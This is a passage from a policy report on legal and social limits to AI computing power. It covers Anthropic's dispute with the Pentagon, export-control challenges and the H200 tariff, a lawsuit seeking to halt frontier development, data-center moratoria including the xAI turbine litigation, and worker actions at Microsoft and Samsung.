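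That refusal mattered as much as the final decision because the Pentagon went on removing Claude, planning to finish by September 30 (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). If Anthropic wins, it will have to persuade the Pentagon to buy Claude again. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

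A court can also find errors in how the government labeled a company and still leave the label in place. On August 18, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled on a suit against the Pentagon by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The court found procedural errors in Hesai's designation but sent the matter back without canceling the label. Lin canceled Anthropic's label because she found that the Pentagon had violated the law's substantive requirements as well as its procedures.

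The safest way for a government to punish an AI company on security grounds is to stop buying from it. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers. The order for other companies to shun Anthropic would have hurt it most, and the government gave that order up without arguing for it. Anthropic gave evidence that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit, which was considering only the narrower label, doubted the damage and noted that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion.

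The D.C. Circuit's reading could also complicate controls built into chips. National Law Review points out that it could cover any supplier able to cut off a customer or change a product through updates. Representative Foster proposes chips that stop working without a license, which would let their makers cut off customers. Congress could then require a feature that the Pentagon may treat as a security risk.

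### Why export controls are hard to challenge

Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets judges cancel arbitrary or unauthorized agency decisions. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. A company that BIS denies a license or puts on the Entity List therefore cannot ask a judge to decide whether BIS had good evidence and sound reasons.

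A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution, because judges assume that Congress did not mean to block such claims unless it clearly said so. It can also argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but this claim is very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass and limited it to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its authority and violates a specific prohibition.

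Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried this after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor. It argued that the Act did not let BIS list companies for human rights abuses. Ordinary review was unavailable, so Esquel had to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit found that BIS had not done so and refused to suspend the listing. Alibaba's blacklisted subsidiary Apex would face the same test if it sued. It would also struggle to bring a constitutional claim, since the Supreme Court has held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the Constitution.

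A company has more room to argue once BIS tries to penalize it. BIS must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, and in a criminal case prosecutors must persuade a jury. In either case, the company can argue that the rule did not cover what it did. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud without a jury trial, and a company facing a BIS fine might claim the same right. BIS could respond that the Court has long allowed agencies to decide foreign trade cases themselves.

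Another 2024 decision, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. It helps challengers less than this suggests, because the Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which BIS is largely exempt. The decision should matter most in prosecutions, where judges already interpret the law independently.

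### May BIS regulate rented computing?

The Export Control Reform Act covers the movement of goods, software and technology, but renting out a chip is a service. The legality of the November 2026 rule depends on whether BIS can treat a change in who rents a chip as a movement of goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a good legal case against chip sellers. It has long required licenses for goods based on how they will be used, even when exporting the same goods for another use would be lawful. A rule against shipping chips to a data center that will serve large Chinese customers is this kind of control, and the seller is exporting the chips.

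The case against data center operators is weaker. Suppose an operator in Johor lawfully received its chips in 2025 and signs a Chinese tenant in 2027. The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, but BIS calls this an "in-country transfer" because their end use has changed from permitted to prohibited. WilmerHale says this appears to expand BIS's authority to services that foreign companies provide, and doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule.

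Challengers would also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported but Congress has not passed. Its backers in Congress said it would expand BIS's powers, which suggests that both they and BIS thought the existing law fell short. The government's best answer is that a bill's failure to pass proves very little. Members may vote for a bill to remove doubt about a power, and this one would go further than the rule by letting BIS regulate remote use directly.

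The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs gives challengers another argument. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held six to three that a president's emergency power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. A challenger could say that BIS has likewise stretched general words to cover a power Congress never granted. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine that Congress must speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic importance. Tariffs are also taxes, which the Constitution reserves to Congress, whereas Congress has already delegated broad control over exports to the executive.

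BIS would therefore probably defeat a direct challenge to the rule, because a challenger would have to show a plain violation and the law is at most unclear. BIS would have a much weaker case if it tried to punish companies for renting out chips before November 2026. Due process requires fair notice of what the law forbids. National Law Review (2026) points out that when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it also said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited rentals to Chinese customers. An operator that read this as permission would have a strong defense.

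The companies best placed to sue BIS have reasons not to. Nvidia could show lost sales, and an American cloud company could show a lost tenant, which would give either one standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury that a court can remedy. But both need licenses from BIS, which decides applications case by case. A foreign data center would have standing too, but fewer constitutional arguments and the same need for new chips. Groups that want BIS to be stricter have almost no way to bring a case, because judges rarely order an agency to enforce the law against someone else.

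### Is the 25% cut an export tax?

The Constitution says that Congress may not tax "Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court takes this literally. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods. Two years later, in *United States v. U.S. Shoe*, it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge depended on the cargo's value instead of the services the exporter used. A charge of a quarter of an H200's price is likewise unrelated to the cost of processing a license. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids fees for license applications.

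The administration tried to avoid the problem by collecting the money when the chips enter the United States. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, and BIS's January 2026 rule requires an American laboratory to test them before they go to China. That month Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, but exempted those for American data centers and several other domestic uses. The tariff could have raised about $600 million on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China.

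The government's best argument is that the charge is an import duty. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court's decision on emergency tariffs concerned a different statute and does not affect Section 232. The government could also argue that a Taiwanese chip that passes briefly through a US laboratory is not exported "from any State".

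A judge who looked at how the tariff works might not be persuaded. The chips enter the country only because BIS requires it, and the tariff falls mainly on chips that are about to leave. It is also odd to tax an import as a security threat when the importer plans to send it to China. This challenge looks stronger than the one to the rental rule because it relies on a specific constitutional ban. The 15% share that Nvidia agreed to pay on H20 sales in 2025 would be even harder to defend because it was not a tariff. The government could argue that Nvidia agreed to pay, but it generally may not make a license conditional on a payment the Constitution forbids it to take.

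Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff because it pays the tariff, but it would rather keep 75% of a sale than lose the license. An importer normally has two years to claim back an unlawful tariff of this kind in the Court of International Trade, so Nvidia could wait to sue until it no longer needs the administration's goodwill. If it won, it would get its money back, but the ruling would not restrict the trade, and the chips would already be in China. Ordinary taxpayers and individual members of Congress usually lack standing to sue.

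### The suit to halt frontier development

One lawsuit asks a court to impose a limit that no government has adopted, while the other disputes concern limits on what governments may do. On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

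California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unfair" is broad enough to let a plaintiff challenge conduct that no other statute prohibits. A private plaintiff cannot win damages under this law, but a judge can order a company to stop the conduct. The executives' warnings are useful evidence because it is hard for a company to dismiss a danger that its own leaders have described.

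The nonprofits' first difficulty is standing, because since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property as a result of the practice it challenges. Their best precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court allowed an organization to sue because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits will have to show that they diverted resources to deal with frontier AI, not merely to prepare the lawsuit. Attorney General Bonta, who is suing OpenAI under the same law, does not have to show any loss.

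The companies will also argue that the question belongs to legislators. California judges may refuse to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to set complex economic policy. The legislature considered frontier models and chose, in SB 53, to require safety plans and incident reports rather than stop development. The nonprofits can reply that requiring a report on an activity is not the same as approving it. They would be right on the law, because a statute protects a company from an unfairness claim only if it clearly permits the conduct. Even so, few trial judges would want to halt an industry based on a word as general as "unfair".

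A judge would have to define "most advanced" in the order. The judge could borrow SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but would then need a way to check training runs without the developers' cooperation. Many large data centers are also outside California, and the law generally does not cover conduct in other states, so the companies could dispute whether it applies to a training run in Tennessee. The order would not stop developers that are not defendants, including every Chinese developer.

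The lawsuit is unlikely to stop a training run, but it could produce evidence. If the judge allows the case past the first motions, plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Those documents might include the compute records and risk assessments that regulators have trouble getting. By December 5 the suit was 23 days old, so the companies had hardly had time to answer. A defendant has 30 days after receiving the papers to respond in a California court and 21 in a federal one.

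### Untested challenges to monitoring at home

Any system for checking training runs inside the United States would lead to its own lawsuits. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) predicted that companies would resist chip monitoring on grounds of privacy and commercial secrecy, even if the monitoring revealed little. It cited Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before a court heard the dispute, so judges never settled whether the government could force Apple to help.

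**Inspections without a warrant.** The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. The Supreme Court allows surprise inspections without a warrant only in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to add hotels to the list and struck down a rule requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. Cloud companies could argue that their customer records are similar to those registers.

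The government's best answer is to get a warrant. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace inspector can obtain one without suspecting a particular business, as long as the business was chosen under a neutral plan. Choosing data centers at random should qualify, and a judge can approve the visit without telling the owner in advance. For customer records, the government can issue a demand that the company may contest before a judge. This takes longer, but a delay of days still leaves time to enforce a limit on training runs that last for months.

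Permanent equipment is harder to justify. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court held that a law forcing a landlord to accept a small cable box on her roof had taken her property, so she was owed compensation. The owner of a computing cluster could make the same claim about an inspector's cameras and meters. To address this, the government could make the equipment a condition of a permit to operate a large cluster, since the Court has said that reasonable inspections required as a condition of a permit are generally not a taking.

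**Trade secrets.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's confidential data as property and held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing it. An AI developer would have a strong claim to the same protection for its model weights. But under the Constitution, the government can usually take property if it pays for it, so a trade secret claim is more likely to make monitoring expensive than to stop it.

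The government can reduce the compensation it might owe developers by collecting less information. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that chips record only limited information, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a run has passed a threshold, and never the training data. Recording only whether a run has passed the threshold would be easier to defend than recording a snapshot. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets. Neither protection would help much under the MIRI draft treaty, which would pass what inspectors collect to China. A developer whose weights went to a foreign competitor could claim their full value, perhaps billions of dollars.

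**Code as speech.** In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the license requirement unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other appeals courts have since accepted that code can be speech, but they give the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

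A developer could argue that a ban on large training runs restricts its speech by stopping it from creating and publishing a model. The government would answer that the ban is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, regardless of the model's output, just as a noise limit applies to a concert regardless of the music. Courts uphold such rules if they serve an important purpose and do not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in January 2025, when it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States.

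This answer seems strong for a cap on training and for confidential reports to an agency. It is weaker for a ban on publishing a finished model's weights, which looks much more like the license requirement Bernstein challenged. The government would have to prove that the particular model was dangerous, and the amount of compute used to train it would be poor evidence of danger.

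## Local opposition to data centers

A company that has lawfully bought chips still needs land, electricity and usually water to run them. Town councils, state regulators and utilities decide who gets these, mostly under laws that were not written with AI in mind. Residents can contest these decisions, and by mid-2026 they had formed opposition groups in every US state except Hawaii.

### The gas turbines behind Colossus 2

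xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Its Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but much of its electricity comes from gas turbines in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, argues that xAI turned to turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power, according to IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'*.

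The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a major source of pollution. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would be exempt. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines that summer and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). At the end of July, the company said it had 69.

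The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued in April 2026, represented by two environmental law groups, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center. They want a federal court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* estimates that the 27 turbines in the complaint could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, half a mile from the nearest homes. Southaven residents have brought a separate class action over the noise.

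xAI replied that it had relied on the state's exemption and that the NAACP had no standing. It also argued that only the executive branch may enforce federal law, which would make the Clean Air Act's provision for lawsuits by citizens unconstitutional. The Justice Department took xAI's side in June. Its filing said the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations, as Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported.

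Judge Debra Brown refused the department's request to dismiss the case on October 19. She held that the government may join a citizen's suit but cannot end it. Officials can block such a suit only by bringing and diligently pursuing their own, and the Environmental Protection Agency had not sued xAI. Four days later the department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the case could not continue over the government's objection (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

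On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state's opinion did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or whether to stop the turbines while the case continues.

### What changed at the site

So far the dispute has affected where Colossus 2 gets its power more than how much it uses. On July 30, xAI announced an agreement with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines. The removal will take until July 2027, and a permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant will replace them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). The agreement came three and a half months after the NAACP sued, so the suit may well have contributed to it, but the company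 also needed a permanent supply.

Construction continued throughout. In March the company applied for a permit for a $659 million building, and it now plans to install about 860,000 Nvidia GB300 processors across four buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Engadget expects that removing the turbines will not slow the expansion.

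xAI told the court that an order to switch off the turbines immediately would force its operations to "precipitously shut down". The 27 turbines in the complaint can generate 495 megawatts. At about one kilowatt per H100, that would power 495,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in six days at 40% utilization. None of the training thresholds now in law could stop such a run.

The penalties are harder to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. A single violation lasting a year would carry a maximum penalty of $45 million, a small sum for a company that has invested more than $20 billion in the area. Counting a separate violation for each of the 27 turbines would raise the maximum to about $1.2 billion.

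### Moratoria

A moratorium temporarily stops officials from accepting or approving applications, usually so that they can write permanent rules. Legislators proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Maine's fell one vote short in the House, and a South Dakota committee tabled another. In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for data centers drawing more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order on July 14, which Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) describes as the first statewide moratorium. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that other states were wary of following her, although most had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

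In North Carolina alone, more than 30 local governments have adopted pauses since February. But many of these measures are more limited than they sound. Guilford County planned a moratorium when it had no applications. Pima County, Arizona, paused new data centers for 120 days, but not the two projects residents had complained about, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026).

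Exemptions for small sites matter most for compute governance. Durham County's nine-month moratorium exempts data centers under 100,000 square feet that use closed-loop cooling and no diesel backup generators (WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026)). Koopmanschap and Barten allow 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100s, so a building just under Durham's limit could hold more than 40,000. The New York bill would also have exempted a site with nearly 20,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five months.

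Local governments also risk being sued. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium after a state senator told them they had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). The Goldwater Institute, a conservative legal group, has demanded that Pima County rescind its pause. Mondaq reports that several places have withdrawn or replaced their moratoriums after developers went to court.

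### The November elections

Voters supported tighter control of data centers in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by November 4, 2026, according to figures from the election reference site Ballotpedia, cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). This is strong evidence of local anger but weaker evidence of national opinion, because campaigners tend to put measures on the ballot where they expect to win. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll, which covered a broader group, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined AI with data centers, so the answers do not show how many people were worried about dangerous models and how many about electricity bills.

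The ballot measures have changed some policies directly, and Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027 six days after the vote. The larger effects will depend on new governors. Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and those states hold 41% of planned US data center capacity, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). Campaign promises may turn into narrow orders with exemptions, as New York's bill did.

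### How much has opposition stopped?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, produces the most widely cited count. It tracks local disputes and adds up the announced value of projects that opposition has blocked or delayed.

| Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | – | About $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

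These totals overstate what opponents have permanently prevented, because a delayed project may still open. Companies also announce far more data centers than they build, and some of the projects that opponents fought would have failed anyway for lack of power or tenants. Data Center Watch calls its research objective and nonpartisan, but it sells its second-quarter report, which its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) advertises. Developers have more reason to buy such a report if opposition looks like a serious risk.

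The largest cloud companies expected to spend $745 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The projects disputed in the first half of the year were worth about a quarter of that. The comparison is rough because a project's announced value may cover several years of spending.

Cleanview, which sells its data, tracks construction by examining satellite images each month and recording when a building's foundation and steel appear. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September 2026, 28% less than in the previous quarter. They then started 4.6 gigawatts in October, the second-highest monthly figure on record. Three very large buildings accounted for more than a third of October's total. If work on them had begun a month earlier, the quarterly fall would have been 14%. Cleanview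 does not show that opposition caused the fall, and shortages of turbines or grid connections could also have caused it.

The data centers under construction matter more than this quarterly change. They total 58 gigawatts, compared with 65 gigawatts already operating, and most of the promised pauses would affect only projects that have not started. US capacity could nearly double even if governors kept every promise.

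### The permitting law of December 3

A month after the elections, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which makes it easier to build energy projects and data centers. The House had passed it 249 to 176 and the Senate 62 to 33, with support from unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

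Agencies now generally have two years to complete an environmental impact statement and 90 days to issue the remaining permits. Opponents have 150 days to bring many kinds of legal challenge, according to The Ritz Herald (2026). The usual limit for suing over a federal agency's decision is six years. The permitting law also restricts who may sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

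In return, new data centers must have a plan to pay for the extra electricity supply they need or build their own. The September draft applied its main consumer protections to computing loads of 20 megawatts or more, and counted sites under common ownership together, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). The draft also gave federal energy regulators 270 days to revise their policy on charging data centers for transmission. If the final law kept that deadline, regulators have until August 30, 2027.

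These duties address a real but variable cost. The Brattle Group, a consultancy, modeled the effect of adding one very large customer to different power grids. This lowered other customers' rates by up to about 6% in some cases and raised them by about 9% in others, depending on spare capacity, whether the demand appeared as promised, and how regulators set charges (Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*).

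Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat known for his work on climate change, sponsored the act and expects it to lower electricity costs and greatly reduce emissions. Senator Ed Markey, a fellow Democrat, called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centers, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). More than 120 legal scholars opposed the Senate's version, warning that developers could finish a project even after a court found its approval had violated environmental review law, according to Gumm (2026), in *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices*. Gumm also cites models in which the average household saves only $50 to $78 a year on electricity, and not until 2040. Both sides could be right, because the same law can speed up both power lines for wind farms and gas plants for data centers.

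The act leaves zoning, opponents' strongest tool, to states and local governments, so a county can still refuse a data center that federal agencies would approve quickly. The act may also have little effect on the NAACP's case. The Los Angeles Times' *House approves largest overhaul of permitting rules since clean energy era began* (2026) lists four environmental laws that the act narrows, and the Clean Air Act is not among them.

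### What permits and neighbors reveal

Local disputes produce information that an inspector could use, and Epoch AI already relies on air permits to find and measure data centers. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that emails from the regulator revealed 59 turbines in Southaven, about twice as many as xAI had admitted. Journalists used a thermal camera on a drone to show that turbines were running. Tom's Hardware reports that residents elsewhere learned of a data center only after it had used 29 million gallons of water and their water pressure had dropped.

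An air permit is an especially useful source of information about a site that generates its own electricity, because utilities have little record of such a site. Mississippi's exemption therefore removed a source of information as well as a pollution check. If Brown's reading of the law survives an appeal, other developers will find it harder to avoid applying for a permit by putting a large power plant on trailers.

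Grid operators may soon hold better records too. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, has asked regulators to approve a registry of all customers that use 50 megawatts or more at one location (The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026)). The September draft of the permitting act also required new reports on data center demand. Those reports could partly replace the information the public would lose if agencies reviewed fewer projects in detail.

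None of these records shows what the chips are computing, and officials may not be able to confirm even the power figures. A Durham County commissioner said she did not know how the county would check whether a data center was using the amount of electricity it had certified. PJM's registry would also omit a 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100s.

### Who loses the computing power, and where it goes

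Opponents mostly cite electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Data centers cause these problems whether they are used to recommend videos or train frontier models, so local decisions limit both uses. A developer short of capacity might also serve fewer users to protect its most important training run. Opposition could therefore slow the growth of computing power more than it delays the most dangerous projects.

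A few efforts do target AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop data center construction until Congress protects the public from AI's dangers, and the nonprofits suing in San Francisco want a court to halt frontier development. Neither has succeeded. In July, the Republican chair of a House committee rejected a proposed federal moratorium because he thought it would weaken the United States against China, PYMNTS reported.

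Opponents of moratoria predict that developers will build elsewhere. Two North Carolina legislators suggested "Maybe Virginia. Maybe overseas," according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. The prediction is plausible, but it comes from people arguing against the pauses, and no public study seems to have tracked where the computing power went after projects were blocked. The Memphis case is only weak evidence. xAI put its turbines in a state that did not require permits for them, but the site was also close to the data center, and nothing public shows which reason mattered more.

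Moving a data center from North Carolina to Virginia would make little difference to AI enforcement, since the same federal law applies in both. Moving it abroad could make it harder for American inspectors to reach, although the seller might need a chip export license, which could carry reporting conditions. Developers might also divide projects among smaller buildings to qualify for exemptions like Durham's, and those sites are the most likely to go unnoticed in satellite images and grid registries.

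## Workers as builders, objectors and informants

Workers who build a data center, make its chips or run its software have more say over how those chips are used than residents, who can refuse the site land or power but have little say over its use once it opens. Workers have used strikes, protests and leaks to influence who gets computing power, though seldom to limit AI.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

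In September 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to an Israeli intelligence agency, although no government had ordered it to.

Microsoft employees had been objecting for about a year to the company's work for Israel's military. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, was named after Microsoft's cloud service. In October 2024, the company fired two members who had organized an unauthorized vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien, 2024). Staff concerns also helped prompt a review. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025).

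On August 6, the Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article republished by the Irish Examiner. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later.

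As protests escalated, police arrested 25 people in eight days, including seven who had occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest*. Microsoft fired four employees, two of them for the sit-in (The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025)). On September 25, Smith told staff that the company had disabled the services.

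The press report seems to have mattered most. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, thanked the Guardian and said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft's customer privacy commitments prevented it from accessing. The sit-in cannot have caused the second review, which had already begun. Earlier protests may have made the company more willing to act, and investors were also pressing it. But the review that followed months of staff pressure found nothing, while specific evidence from insiders led to a cutoff in seven weeks.

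Microsoft relied on its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never opened the unit's files. Those records showed how much storage in the Netherlands the Israeli defense ministry was using and that it was using AI services. A cloud company could check a suspicious training run similarly, using its bills and contracts. But Microsoft had its records in May and missed the problem until someone told it where to look.

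### Did the cutoff hold?

Microsoft does not appear to have restored the services. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the findings unchanged. But Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, well before the cutoff, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. By May 2026, Israeli defense units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Globes adds that Amazon's and Google's contracts are believed to make it hard for either company to cancel services unilaterally.

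The unit therefore lost a supplier in the cutoff, but probably not much computing power. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observes that private companies as well as governments can now use "kill switches" against state programs. One company's kill switch has little effect if a competitor will take the customer. Export controls avoid this problem because they bind every American seller at once.

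Microsoft also continued most of its business in the relationship. Its contract to supply the defense ministry with about $125 million of software licenses runs until 2027, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet citing a report by Middle East Eye. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked the company to suspend any business that contributed to abuses.

The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026, after an investigation into whether his office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) notes that the final report does not mention his departure. In fall 2025, Microsoft had already given employees an anonymous way to report misuse of its technology. Such reports could provide evidence sooner than a protest would, but the company still decides what to do with it.

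### Construction unions

American construction unions have generally welcomed data centers, because building them employs large numbers of electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers. Their main federation, North America's Building Trades Unions, has supported the projects and pressed developers to use union labor. A moratorium would threaten their members' jobs, so on this issue the unions' interests are closer to those of developers than to those of residents fighting the projects.

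No major union appears to have taken a position on chip export controls or on a cap on training runs. The nearest example is the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which in 2024 urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Actors, who worry about AI copying their work, had much less to lose from such a law than electricians would from a limit on data centers.

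Builders could delay new computing capacity by striking. A new chip plant cannot open without concrete haulers, for example. Chen (2026) reports in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* that a strike by South Korean haulers in June 2026 disrupted construction at Samsung and SK Hynix chip plants, and warns that a long stoppage could also affect production schedules.

### The Samsung bonus dispute

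Samsung is one of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs. In 2026 its workers demanded a larger share of the profits from the AI boom. On April 23, many of them attended a rally and then skipped the night shift. Output that night fell 58% in Samsung's foundry business and 18% in memory, according to union figures reported in Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops 18% overnight as workers protest over pay* (2026). Samsung declined to comment.

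These percentages represent small losses over a full quarter. The factories run three shifts a day, or about 273 a quarter, so losing 18% of one shift's memory output reduces the quarter's production by about 0.07%.

The union then planned an 18-day strike from May 21. Analysts forecast that it would reduce DRAM supply by 3% to 4%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026). DRAM is the memory that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory. Restarting the automated lines could have taken another two to three weeks.

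On May 18 a court ordered the union to keep normal staffing during the strike for safety systems and for protecting unfinished wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), with a penalty of 100 million won, or about $66,000, for each day of violation (The Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*). Two days later, government mediators helped the union and Samsung reach a deal, and the union called off the strike (Associated Press' *Samsung’s union puts off strike after reaching last-minute wage deal with management*).

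Samsung may have lost some production anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had begun putting fewer wafers into its lines before the strike date, because stopping partway through means scrapping wafers that cost $20,000 each. Samsung does not seem to have published the size of any loss. Its operating profit from April to June was more than 19 times that of a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Chip prices had risen so much that the profit is a poor guide to output, but it shows that the dispute did the company no serious financial harm.

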